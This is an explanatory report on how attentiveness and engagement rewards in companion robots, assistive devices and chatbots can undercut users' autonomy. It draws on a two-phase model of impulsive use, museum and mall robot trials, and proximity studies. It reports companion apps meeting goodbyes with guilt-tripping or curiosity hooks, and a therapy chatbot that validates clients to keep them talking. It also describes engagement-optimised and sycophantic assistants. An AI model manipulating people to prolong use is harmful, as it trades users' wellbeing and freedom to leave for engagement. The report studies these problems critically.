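# Attentive Robots and Assistants: When Closeness, Engagement and Readiness to Help Limit the People Served

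## What attentive systems are built to do, and what autonomy means for their users

Companion robots, powered aids for weak limbs and chatbots all respond to a person from moment to moment, and their designers have to define a good response in numbers. Very often the numbers measure attention: how near the machine stays, how long the person keeps interacting, how quickly and how often help arrives. This report calls such a goal an attentiveness objective. It may serve the person well, but it may also make a machine crowd someone who wants to be left alone, or finish a movement that a patient was about to finish unaided. The evidence comes from robotics, rehabilitation and chatbot research, where researchers measure different things and do not always mean the same thing by "autonomy".

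### Three machines and their scores

The isolation of older people in their homes was the reason Eirale, Martini and Chiaberge (2022), in *RL-DWA Omnidirectional Motion Planning for Person Following in Domestic Assistance and Monitoring*, gave for building a wheeled robot that follows someone from room to room. A camera finds the person, a conventional planner steers towards them and stops a little short, and a learned component turns the robot so that the person stays in view. The team trained that component by reinforcement learning: a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour so that the numbers add up to more. The number is the reward. The rule that comes out of the training, which takes in what the robot senses and gives back the next action, is the policy. Apart from a penalty for jerky turning, the reward here is

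1 − 2√(|Δθ|/π)

where Δθ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the person. A robot that faces the person exactly scores 1, one that is 45 degrees off scores 0, and one with its back turned scores −1. Whether the person wants a camera on them at that moment does not enter into it.

Other designers reward a robot according to its distance from the person. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vu and Liu, 2026), the robot earns a fixed 50 points whenever it is within 0.75 metres of the person. Further out, it gains points as the gap shrinks and loses them as the gap grows. But it loses 200 points for getting too close to an obstacle, and a separate controller keeps it out of the person's intimate zone. A test run still counts as a failure if the robot spends more than five seconds over 2 metres away, even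 when it has stopped or taken a detour to keep a safe and polite distance. Vu and Liu tried the robot with ten people aged 20 to 30, so how a slow walker of 80 would respond to it is an open question. The reward in *LBGP* (2020), a system for a robot that goes ahead of the person, favours a larger gap, peaking at 1.5 metres and turning negative within 1 metre.

A powered brace for an arm weakened by a stroke works on another signal, movement error, which is the distance between the hand and a planned path. When the patient reaches for a cup, sensors measure this error and motors push the hand back towards the path to reduce it. The device need not learn, since an engineer can write the rule by hand. But motors strong enough to move the arm unaided will bring the error close to zero whether or not the patient's own muscles contract.

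For a chatbot the signal is engagement, a measure of how much or how long a person interacts with a system. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes work on Chai, an app for chatting with artificial characters. Chai's engineers trained programs to score replies by whether the user was likely to continue the conversation, to accept the reply without asking for a different one, or both. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how the groups behave. The test measured retention, the share of the original users still coming back, after 30 days. Compared with a version without such scoring, retention was 12 per cent higher when replies were scored for continued conversation, 25 per cent higher when they were scored for acceptance, and 30 per cent higher when they were scored for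 both. Scoring for continued conversation was therefore the least effective of the three even at bringing users back. None of these figures measures whether the conversations benefited users.

Angle, distance, movement error and continued chat are all proxies, measurable things that stand in for what the designer or the user wants. Designers need them because sensors cannot give a training program a direct measure of benefit to the person.

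### Autonomy, agency and progress

Autonomy is a person's ability to make decisions based on their own values and without outside pressure. Engineers often use the word for a machine's ability to act unsupervised, which is better called automation. People also confuse autonomy with managing alone.

*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 publications on robots in healthcare, education and the home. Its first list of values included independence under autonomy, but six experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology reviewed the list and recommended separating the two. The revised list defines autonomy as freedom of thought from outside influence. A robot that wears someone down until she agrees to a walk would therefore affect her autonomy. Agency covers the physical side: whether the robot lessens the user's reliance on other people,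 whether the user comes to rely on the robot, and whether it ever constrains or forces them, as it would by refusing to let go of someone's arm.

The distinction between autonomy and agency is not clear-cut. The definition of agency that the group borrowed concerns acting on one's beliefs and values, which has little to do with the body. The scheme also counts emotional dependence against autonomy but physical dependence against agency, though one robot could easily produce both. The distinction is still worth keeping because a system can protect one and damage the other. Psychologists also use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of causing what happens through one's own actions, and this experience can be mistaken. For example, a patient may feel in charge of a movement that the motors are largely producing. Progress is a lasting gain in what a person can do without the system,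 so an improvement in reach that is present only while the brace is switched on does not count.

### Four things a person can lose

The loss of autonomy that ethicists discuss most readily is the loss of freedom to decide. Abbo and colleagues include persuasion and nudging here, and are particularly concerned about robots that promote their manufacturer's interests to children or older people who do not notice. They also include attachment, arguing that a person who relies on a robot emotionally is less free in relation to it. The *Autonomy* page of HRI Value Compass, a web tool that came out of their review, mentions older adults who grieved when a long stay with a robot ended.

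A person can lose physical control while their mind stays free. The experts gave the example of rehabilitation, where a robot should follow the patient's pace and commands, and where pushing too hard is coercion even if the exercise is good for the patient.

People lose skills slowly and may not notice. The experts worried about the loss of cooking and reasoning skills, although one wondered whether people might gain new and better abilities instead. HRI Value Compass' *Agency* adds that someone who has come to depend on a robot will struggle when it breaks down. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, participants feared that handing tasks to robots would also make them less competent at caring.

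The last loss is time and space alone. A robot that is always in the room may make people act as if they are being watched, even when it records nothing. One of the experts compared this effect to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. The size of the loss depends on who would otherwise be there. A participant in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* found it a strain to be pleasant to human assistants all day and expected to relax more easily with a robot, so for that person a robot would offer more solitude than the existing arrangement.

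### Relying on others and staying autonomous

None of this makes self-reliance the goal. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on technology for disabled people and found that they often wrote "autonomy" where they meant independence. A person can have one without the other. Someone who has a carer do a task because operating the device is not worth the effort may be fully autonomous in that choice, while someone else may manage alone only because nobody offered an alternative. Even a powered wheelchair user's independence relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs. The paper reserves "dependence" for having to accept terms that somebody else imposes, whether the person is alone with a machine or has human help. It proposes that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?"

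Relational accounts of autonomy go further and hold that other people can be part of what makes a decision one's own. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) applies this idea to dementia. Friends and relatives know what the person has cared about, so they can help work out what the person would want, act on that rather than on their own interests, and give reasons for what they did. On this view, the people around someone who can no longer do these things alone can preserve much of that person's autonomy, which an individualistic view would count as lost. Kropf thinks robots can contribute to some extent in the early stages of dementia by encouraging movement, conversation and contact with others.

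A reward for closeness does not account for what the person used to value, and a robot cannot take responsibility for a decision. The relational argument therefore supports a robot only as a tool of people who know what the person valued and can answer for the decision. Those people may also misjudge. According to *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns*, some research has found that caregivers see more benefit in home technology than do older adults, who may feel they can get by without it.

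### What older people ask for

In *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) had 13 people aged 60 to 70 sit in a projected living room and interact with two of four assistants each: a disembodied voice, a smart speaker, a robot cat and a humanoid called Ziggy. All four had the same abilities. The assistant spoke first in half of the eight tasks, and not always tactfully. It once interrupted the participant in the bathroom because of possible dehydration, and once brought up how often they went to the toilet.

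The researchers drew the four roles in their title from the interviews. People felt that a pet or a tool left their independence alone and that a carer or a warden reduced it, but they could imagine growing fond only of pets and carers. One machine could fill several roles. Alice thought of Ziggy as a remote carer with her interests at heart but wanted it to be less "in your face", while Sarah found it threatening because she could not tell what it would do next. Yet participants could accept a robot cat that followed them, since real pets do the same. If this holds up, no single following distance is right, because people see the same approach as company or supervision depending on the robot's form. The sessions lasted little more than an hour and the study was not a statistical comparison, so this is an idea to test rather than an established result. Participants consistently wanted to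 control how forward the device was. Sarah asked for "a lot of control", and Jenny did not want to feel nagged.

The European project ACCOMPANY was developing a home robot for older people who need some support but have no significant cognitive impairment. It put harder cases to its user panels. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports on nine groups with 55 older people in France, the Netherlands and the UK, who discussed invented householders. Marie resists the walking she needs for her recovery. Frank will not try the internet, where he might find company. Louis does not want anyone to hear about his falls.

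Participants gave great weight to the householder's wishes. One in France said, "if they say no it should be no." But they accepted some persuasion. Many thought it fine to make an online fishing forum easy for Frank to access, and one would have shown it to him by pretending to press the wrong button. They thought Louis should have the chance to get up by himself after a fall, but should not be able to program the robot never to call for help when he can't. The groups did not agree on exactly when the robot should step in.

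They disagreed about Marie's case. Some held that by accepting the robot she had agreed to work with it. Draper and colleagues think this is compatible with her autonomy if she understood the terms and can still withdraw, though she may then lose the robot and everything else it does for her. They also noticed that if the robot is taken away once a person has recovered, as crutches are, a householder who likes having it around has a reason to recover slowly. They criticised how their own project responded to refusals, which was to have the robot or a carer suggest doing the activity together. Although the suggestion sounds kind, it treats an adult's "no" as if it were a child's plea for company.

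These were opinions about stories, from people who did not live with the robot. Findings on control were similar in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, where participants wanted a robot to do routine jobs without being asked but also wanted a veto over it. The older co-designers in *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* welcomed help with medicines, memory and exercise more than body monitoring or emotional support.

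### The case for attentiveness

Attentive technology can also benefit its users, so all this is not an argument for machines that keep their distance. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 interview and focus-group studies with people aged 65 and over. Nineteen dealt with surveillance, and in 16 of those the participants' view was mostly negative. But of the 36 that dealt with relationships with family and carers, 19 reported only benefits, including staying longer in one's own home and relief from loneliness. One participant who lived alone felt safer wearing a monitoring device on the wrist because others could keep track. The review's search dates from March 2022 and only 16 of the studies involved robots, so it provides little evidence about today's conversational assistants.

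*Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* finds that companion robots are often described as easing loneliness and anxiety in people with cognitive impairment, but it also finds worries about outside control. Severe physical impairment changes the balance again, because a person who cannot lift a glass learns nothing from waiting for one. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) therefore warns that too little assistance can harm autonomy as well as too much. One scale it describes has nine levels, from spoken support to doing the whole task. A person may also simply want the help. Most participants in the study of people with physical disabilities expected a robot to give them more freedom, because they could do things when they liked instead of waiting for somebody to arrive.

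The robot that hurries to Louis on the floor and the one that speaks up outside the bathroom may be following the same rule. The cases differ in whether the person needs or wants attention at that moment, which a score based on distance or message counts does not record. At what point does a machine with an improving score begin to leave the person worse off?

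## Why longer use can mean less benefit

Designers often treat long use as a good sign because people choose it. Economists call inferring what people want from what they do revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this reasoning fails when people act on impulse. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would move it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would have done no harm. To work out when more use is good for people and when it is not, they built a mathematical model of someone looking through a feed of posts or videos.

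### A session in two phases

The model divides the person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. After each item, with probability p, it makes the person continue to the next without considering whether to leave. System 2 is reflective. After each item, it stays interested with probability q; otherwise it loses interest and gains nothing more from the session. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average. Staying also means giving up other activities worth W per item.

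A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough. If there is a chance of 1 − q of this happening after each item, it takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six throws on average to get a six with a die. The person gains v − W on each of these items. In the second phase only impulse keeps the person there. This phase may be empty, because the person can leave at once if the last item did not appeal to system 1. Its average length is p/(1 − p), and each item in it brings nothing and costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

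expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to start a session. It takes both phases into account and does not start one if the expected benefit is negative.

If W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0, there is no second phase. The session lasts 5 items, each with a gain of 0.5, for a total benefit of 2.5. If the provider then changes the content so that p rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, an average of one unwanted item follows the five wanted ones. The session grows to 6 items, but the benefit falls to 1.5. When p is about 0.714, there are 2.5 unwanted items on average, so the session lasts 7.5 items and the benefit is zero. If p goes any higher, the person stops coming.

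The provider sees engagement rise with each change and then suddenly disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are longest exactly where the person gains nothing. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

The exit depends on people judging their own weakness correctly. Someone who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.8 expects to gain 1.5 but loses 1.5, and may keep coming back.

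### Two causes of a longer session

The table compares the starting point with four ways of making the session longer. W is 1 throughout.

| Change to the content | p | q | v | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stronger impulse to continue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.833 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Strongest impulse the person will put up with | 0.714 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
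| Less value in each item, spread over more items | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

Two of the changes produce sessions of 6 items, but one gives the person twice the benefit of the other. A provider that sees only average session length rise from 5 to 6 items cannot tell whether p or q has gone up. The provider in the model wants only the user's good, but it still goes wrong because it records session length and not benefit. An outsider who built a browser plug-in to improve people's feeds would have the same problem if the plug-in recorded only engagement.

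The last row of the table involves no impulsive behaviour. The session is twice as long because the person needs more items to get what they came for, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads an answer over ten messages could produce the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, it has either a higher p, or a higher q and a lower v.

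Other records can help show whether people stay out of impulse or interest. A prompt to take a break lets people use system 2 to decide whether to stay, so many should leave if impulse was keeping them there and few if they were still interested. It is also a warning sign if fewer people visit while those who remain stay longer.

Providers can also ask people whether a session was worthwhile, but they need to compare versions of the product, not just individual sessions. In the example with p at 0.5, the longest sessions are the most beneficial, because a very long session usually means the person's interest lasted. A provider that surveyed only users of that version could find that satisfaction rises with session length, even though the increase in p had lowered the average benefit by a full point.

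### When use and benefit rise together

Engagement can still be a useful measure. If p is zero and better content raises both q and v, sessions get longer and people gain more from them.

The two also stay close together if nothing on offer is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the loss in this case. If p is never more than α, and v is always within β of a typical value v₀, then choosing the most engaging content costs the person at most

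2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the expected length of the session that would have benefited them most. With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 5, the limit is 0.28, which is small next to a benefit of about 2.5.

Content that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose an item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, while q and W stay the same. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and increases the benefit from 2.5 to 3.5. Beyond that, the unwanted items reduce the benefit by more than the extra value adds. When p reaches about 0.86, the session lasts almost 11 items and the benefit is zero. A provider that tracked only session length would raise p past 0.5 without noticing that the benefit had started to fall.

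### The work of steering an algorithm

So far the person can only stay or leave. In practice, people also try to teach an algorithm what they like, for example by skipping videos. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what this takes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long the person stays with it. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

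One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for ten minutes at a time and calm music for five. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more listening time by offering only the singer. Calm music produces more listening only if she refuses the singer more than half the time, and each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed.

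Other users make this harder. If most of them favour the singer, the algorithm starts by assuming that she does too, and refusing pays off only if she looks far enough ahead. Write r(b) for the reward she gets from calm music and r(a) for the smaller reward she gets from the singer. The number of recommendations she takes into account must then be greater than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead, or more than 10 if the singer is worth 9. People who look less far ahead accept whatever the algorithm offers, and it ends up steering them.

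A button for showing disinterest makes the task easier, even though pressing it is a small nuisance. In the first example, if pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5, because she can make her wishes known without turning down so many songs.

Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already has an accurate model of their behavior, so steering a real system could well be harder. He also mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating the client's feelings, even when this delays progress. To steer it, a client would have to repeatedly turn away from comforting conversations, which is hard for someone in distress.

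### Comparing use with people's own judgements

If the two-phase account is right, people should regret unwanted time more than total time. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this by surveying 21 people about 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The perceived gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). In an analysis that included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using productivity apps. This fits the role of W in the model, since people lose a lot when they give up sleep or work. Most participants were undergraduates, though, and they reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so people who felt bad about a session may have exaggerated how far it overran.

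Studies of feeds also find a gap between engagement and stated preferences, although its size is uncertain. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that users only slightly preferred the tweets an engagement-based algorithm picked for them to those in a chronological feed, and were less likely to prefer its political picks. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 young adults put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants found their own feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and their feeds had more reliable sources. But the researchers excluded volunteers who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

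It may be possible to narrow the gap. *Compass* (2026) describes a video feed that people adjust by recording what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. They spent a larger share of their viewing time on content they had asked for than users of a baseline feed did. This is partly automatic, since their feeds contained more of it, and we cannot tell from the share whether they watched more or less overall.

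The closest comparison for chatbots uses ratings instead of time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the assistant Claude that might distort people's beliefs, or in which people handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Among more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then feeling that it "wasn't me". This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Asking users later will therefore miss some of the harm, because people do not regret mistakes they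 have not noticed.

People can also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort a piece of writing required predicted their choices best. Participants ranked effort almost as highly as urgency (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06), so their main error was thinking that urgency mattered at all. Misjudging why one wants help is also different from misjudging whether it did any good. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people's accounts of themselves are always right when their behaviour suggests otherwise.

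### How well the model fits companions and robots

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are independent and that the person's preferences stay fixed. The first assumption is reasonable for a feed of unrelated videos, but a companion's replies depend on what the person has just said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is a correlation, and such messages may appear in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

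A goodbye is a fairly clear sign that a person's system 2 has decided to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that popular companion apps answered 37 per cent of goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the app had more to tell. In their experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In the model's terms, the app raises p just as the person is trying to leave.

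The two-systems model's assumption that preferences are fixed is a bigger problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot on weekdays for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with them. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the same weeks people became sadder about parting from the chatbot, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, although for 45 per cent both wanting and liking increased. The model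 could describe any one of those weeks by adjusting v and p, but it cannot explain the change from one week to the next.

A companion may also change how satisfied people are with human company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed whatever users thought with a neutral one. After three weeks, users of the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

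If a companion made other company seem less worthwhile, W would fall, and the formula would give a higher benefit. In the worked example with p at 0.5, lowering W from 1 to 0.9 raises the benefit from 1.5 to 2.1, although the companion has not improved. A person who was about to quit might also stay. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more generally that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing what people want. It compares eight ways of allowing for such changes and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

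One further difficulty with robots is that a single value v cannot represent comfort and progress separately. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 autistic children who had a companion robot at home. Keeping the robot reduced the children's anxiety, but those whose robot the researchers removed improved more in social motivation and in understanding emotions.

The robot, rather than the person, may also be prolonging the encounter. Someone using a feed has to keep watching, but a robot rewarded for closeness, like Vu and Liu's, can earn reward by following someone who has walked away. The time they spend together is therefore weak evidence of what the person wants. And a person who cannot eat without a robotic arm is unlikely to stop using it suddenly, however badly it suits them, so its maker may never see the sharp drop in use that would warn the provider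 of a feed.

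## Robots rewarded for holding attention and staying close

A robot can learn from engagement much as a feed does, but it has to judge engagement by watching people. At The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, England, a wheeled robot called Lindsey guides visitors around the archaeology gallery. Visitors choose one of four tours on its touchscreen, each with five or six stops, and can leave whenever they like. Over an earlier 103 days, visitors started more than 2,300 tours and finished only about 18 per cent of them. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) describe using reinforcement learning to get people to stay longer.

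### A reward for every action

A camera on the robot's head films the visitors, and a trained model gives them an engagement score between 0 and 1 about once a second. In Del Duchetto and Hanheide's examples, a girl looking elsewhere scores low, a man photographing the robot scores medium, and a man looking at the robot's screen scores high. The software averages the scores over each action, such as driving to an exhibit or describing it, and sorts the average into a low (up to 1/3), medium (up to 2/3) or high bin. The reward for the action is a random number from that bin, so it averages 1/6 for low engagement, 1/2 for medium and 5/6 for high.

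No action ever earns less than zero, which has an odd consequence. A complete five-stop tour takes at least 12 actions: an introduction, a drive and a description for each stop, and an ending. If the visitors are bored throughout, the tour earns

12 × 1/6 = 2.0

If they are fascinated for two actions and then leave, it earns

2 × 5/6 ≈ 1.67

A long, dull tour can earn more total reward than a short, engaging one. Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that an always-positive reward favours longer tours, which is what they wanted. The reward depends on the number of actions, not the minutes they take, so a long talk earns no more than a short one. But an extra description counts as another action and earns another reward, as long as it does not drive people away.

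Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would reverse the ranking, because the dull tour would earn −4 and the short one about 0.67. But Lindsey would then earn the most by ending the tour whenever visitors appeared uninterested, even though some of those looking away from the robot might be looking at the exhibit.

### Eight weeks of learning

Under its original fixed policy, Lindsey always visited the stops in the same order, and visitors decided whether to hear more about each exhibit. For the trial, a learning program took over both decisions, starting with records of thousands of earlier tours. Before each new tour, it estimated the reward for each possible action and added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so it halves when the robot has tried an action four times as often. This makes the robot experiment at first and then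 settle on the actions that have earned the most reward.

Lindsey learned for eight weeks from December 2021, then went back to the fixed policy for two weeks so that the researchers could check whether something else, such as people's willingness to linger after the COVID lockdowns, explained any change. Visitors made 22.8 per cent more stops during the learning period than before it, and about 30 per cent more tours reached the end. Both measures fell back when the fixed policy returned, so the new policy probably made the difference. From a starting completion rate of 18 per cent, a 30 per cent rise would still leave about three-quarters of tours unfinished.

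Detected engagement fell during the same eight weeks. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder for the model to detect. But engagement was also lower than in the following two weeks, which masks can explain only if fewer visitors were wearing them by then. Alternatively, the new policy may have kept less interested visitors from leaving. That would lower average engagement even if nobody became less interested, and it is consistent with the reward because total engagement can rise while the average falls.

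Visitors also could no longer choose whether to hear the extra information. Lindsey now decided for them, giving it more often at the start of a tour and later only when engagement was medium or high. The loss was minor, since visitors could walk away at any time, but they had been making this choice well themselves. The trial did not measure what they enjoyed or learned, so it cannot show that the longer tours were better.

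### Rewarding other signs of success

Designers of social robots have also used comfort and attention as rewards, according to a survey by Akalin and Loutfi (2021), *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*. To see how much the choice of reward matters, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. At the start of each encounter, a program chose one of six ways of speaking, which combined a slow, normal or fast pace with concise or detailed wording. It favoured those that had succeeded most often but still tried the others.

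The researchers ran this program three times, with about 480 encounters and a different definition of success each time. When success meant a rating of at least 6 out of 7 from the user, normal speed did best. When it meant that the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye, normal concise speech did best, succeeding 39 per cent of the time. When it meant at least two exchanges between user and robot, slow concise speech and fast detailed speech did equally well, succeeding about 60 per cent of the time. Yet fast detailed speech never led to a goodbye in the run that rewarded goodbyes.

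A speaking style that keeps people in conversation may therefore be poor at letting them finish. The evidence for this is weak, because the program soon stopped choosing fast detailed speech in the goodbye run and tried it only eight times. Normal concise speech also came close to the top styles on exchanges, at 56 per cent. The results are good evidence that the definition of success changes what a robot learns, but they do not establish any particular ranking of the six styles.

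User feedback can also be skewed. Akalin and Loutfi note that people who train robots by giving feedback tend to praise more than they criticise, and give less feedback as they get bored or tired. Song's team required a rating of 6 out of 7 for an encounter to count as a success, because users in their earlier studies had rated so generously that most encounters would have passed with a threshold of 5.

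An engagement score also needs to specify what the person is engaged with. A child absorbed in a game may ignore the robot next to her, and a reward for social engagement would count her concentration as a failure. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (2026) describes a competition for programs that detect engagement, which now includes recordings of children at play, labelled separately for social engagement and engagement in the task. For robots in aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) proposes measuring sustained engagement together with false alarms per resident per day and caregivers' workload. The last two measures would count against a robot that held residents' attention by constantly raising the alarm.

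### A robot that insists on attention

Lindsey's visitors had come to look around, but people often have something else to do. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) had 32 volunteers play a nurse collecting food, drinks and pills for a patient in a mock hospital storeroom. Each did the task twice, once with each of two versions of the same robot. One version followed them closely and offered help when they turned or moved to another table. If they spoke without facing it, it could reply, "I would appreciate it if you look at me when we are talking." The other version kept its distance and answered people whichever way they were facing. It came over when they asked, or when the situation suggested that they needed help.

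The volunteers rated the insistent robot as more intrusive than the reserved one, at 2.88 against 1.91 on a five-point scale. Their engagement ratings differed little, at 3.64 for the insistent robot and 3.57 for the reserved one. Even so, 14 people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the reserved one and three had no preference. Those who liked the insistent robot admitted it was intrusive but enjoyed having company in an unfamiliar place. Some people felt isolated with the reserved robot, while those who preferred it said that frequent interventions undermined their sense of competence.

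The task took longer with the reserved robot (342 seconds against 303), and people spoke to it more often. A designer would therefore have chosen the reserved robot if judging by session length, but the insistent one if judging by time spent close to the person. The volunteers were evenly split, which the designer could not have learned from either measure. Each session lasted only about five minutes, so we do not know how many of the 14 would still want the insistent robot after a week of shifts.

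### How close is comfortable?

Robot designers often borrow distances from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into an intimate zone (up to 45 centimetres), a personal zone (up to 1.2 metres) and a social zone (up to about 3.6 metres). Ye, Situ and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Bench*, use the personal zone in simulated tests of robots that follow people. One measure of comfort is the share of time the robot spends between 0.46 and 1.2 metres from the person. They warn that preferred distances depend on the task, the robot and the person, and that their simulations measure only physical quantities.

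*The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* (Siebert, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives reason to take that warning seriously. In the study, 18 people, mostly students, walked down a corridor while a robot the size of a large toy car followed them, carrying their phone. On average, they found the robot more comfortable, more trustworthy and less obtrusive at about 2 metres than at about 1.2 metres. A robot that always stayed 2 metres away would score zero on *Follow-Bench*'s comfort measure.

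The averages do not show how sharply the participants were divided. Of the ten who were keen on technology, seven preferred the shorter distance of 1.2 metres, while seven of the other eight preferred 2 metres. Overall, ten people preferred 2 metres and eight preferred 1.2, so a robot fixed at either distance would have been wrong for at least eight of the 18. In a later experiment, 24 people tried distances of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres and generally had a better experience at the two longest. They also thought that a person would follow at more than 0.5 metres but less than 2.0, so copying human habits would not necessarily produce the distance people like best in a robot.

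The direction matters as well. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, asked people to stand still while a robot drove past them on different sides. Twenty people did this with a humanoid robot and 21 with a plain wheeled vehicle. Their comfort, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose with distance roughly according to the formula

comfort = 1 + a(1 − e^(−d²/2s²))

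where d is the distance in centimetres between the centre of the person and the centre of the robot, a sets how high comfort can rise, and s sets how much distance it takes. For the humanoid passing in front, a was 6.15 and s was 41.5, so moving the robot from 50 to 90 centimetres away raised comfort from 4.2 to 6.6. Behind the person's back, a was 3.92 and s was 35.7, and the same move raised comfort only from 3.5 to 4.8. Taken literally, the formula implies that a robot behind someone's back can never get above 4.9, even from the next street, so it should not be stretched beyond the distances in the experiment.

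Some participants disliked hearing the robot behind them and feeling the floor vibrate when they couldn't see where it was going. This may bother people less when they know what the robot is there to do. Siebert's participants found that a robot directly behind them matched their expectations better than a robot half a metre to the side.

*Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) tested how people react when a robot comes too close. Either a robot or a stranger approached to within touching distance of each of 85 participants while they stood solving a picture puzzle. Observers scored the strength of their reactions, including facial expressions and steps away, on a combined scale from 3 to 15. The average was 9.7 for the robot and 11.3 for the stranger. People may be more forgiving of robots, or the noise of the motors may have warned them of the approach. Participants showed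 less emotion towards the robot, but the researchers found no difference in physical avoidance. The experiment was too small to rule one out, since the team later calculated that it had needed 136 participants.

Stepping back is an ordinary way to ask for more room, but a reward for closeness, such as Vu and Liu's, can lead the robot to respond by moving forward again.

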